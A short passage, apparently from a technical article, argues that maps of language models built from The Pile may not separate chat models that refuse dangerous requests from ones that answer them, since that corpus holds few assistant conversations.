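For chat models, the gap may be even larger. The Pile consists mainly of articles, web pages, code and legal or scientific documents, not conversations with an assistant. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests could therefore appear very close on the map to one that answers them.
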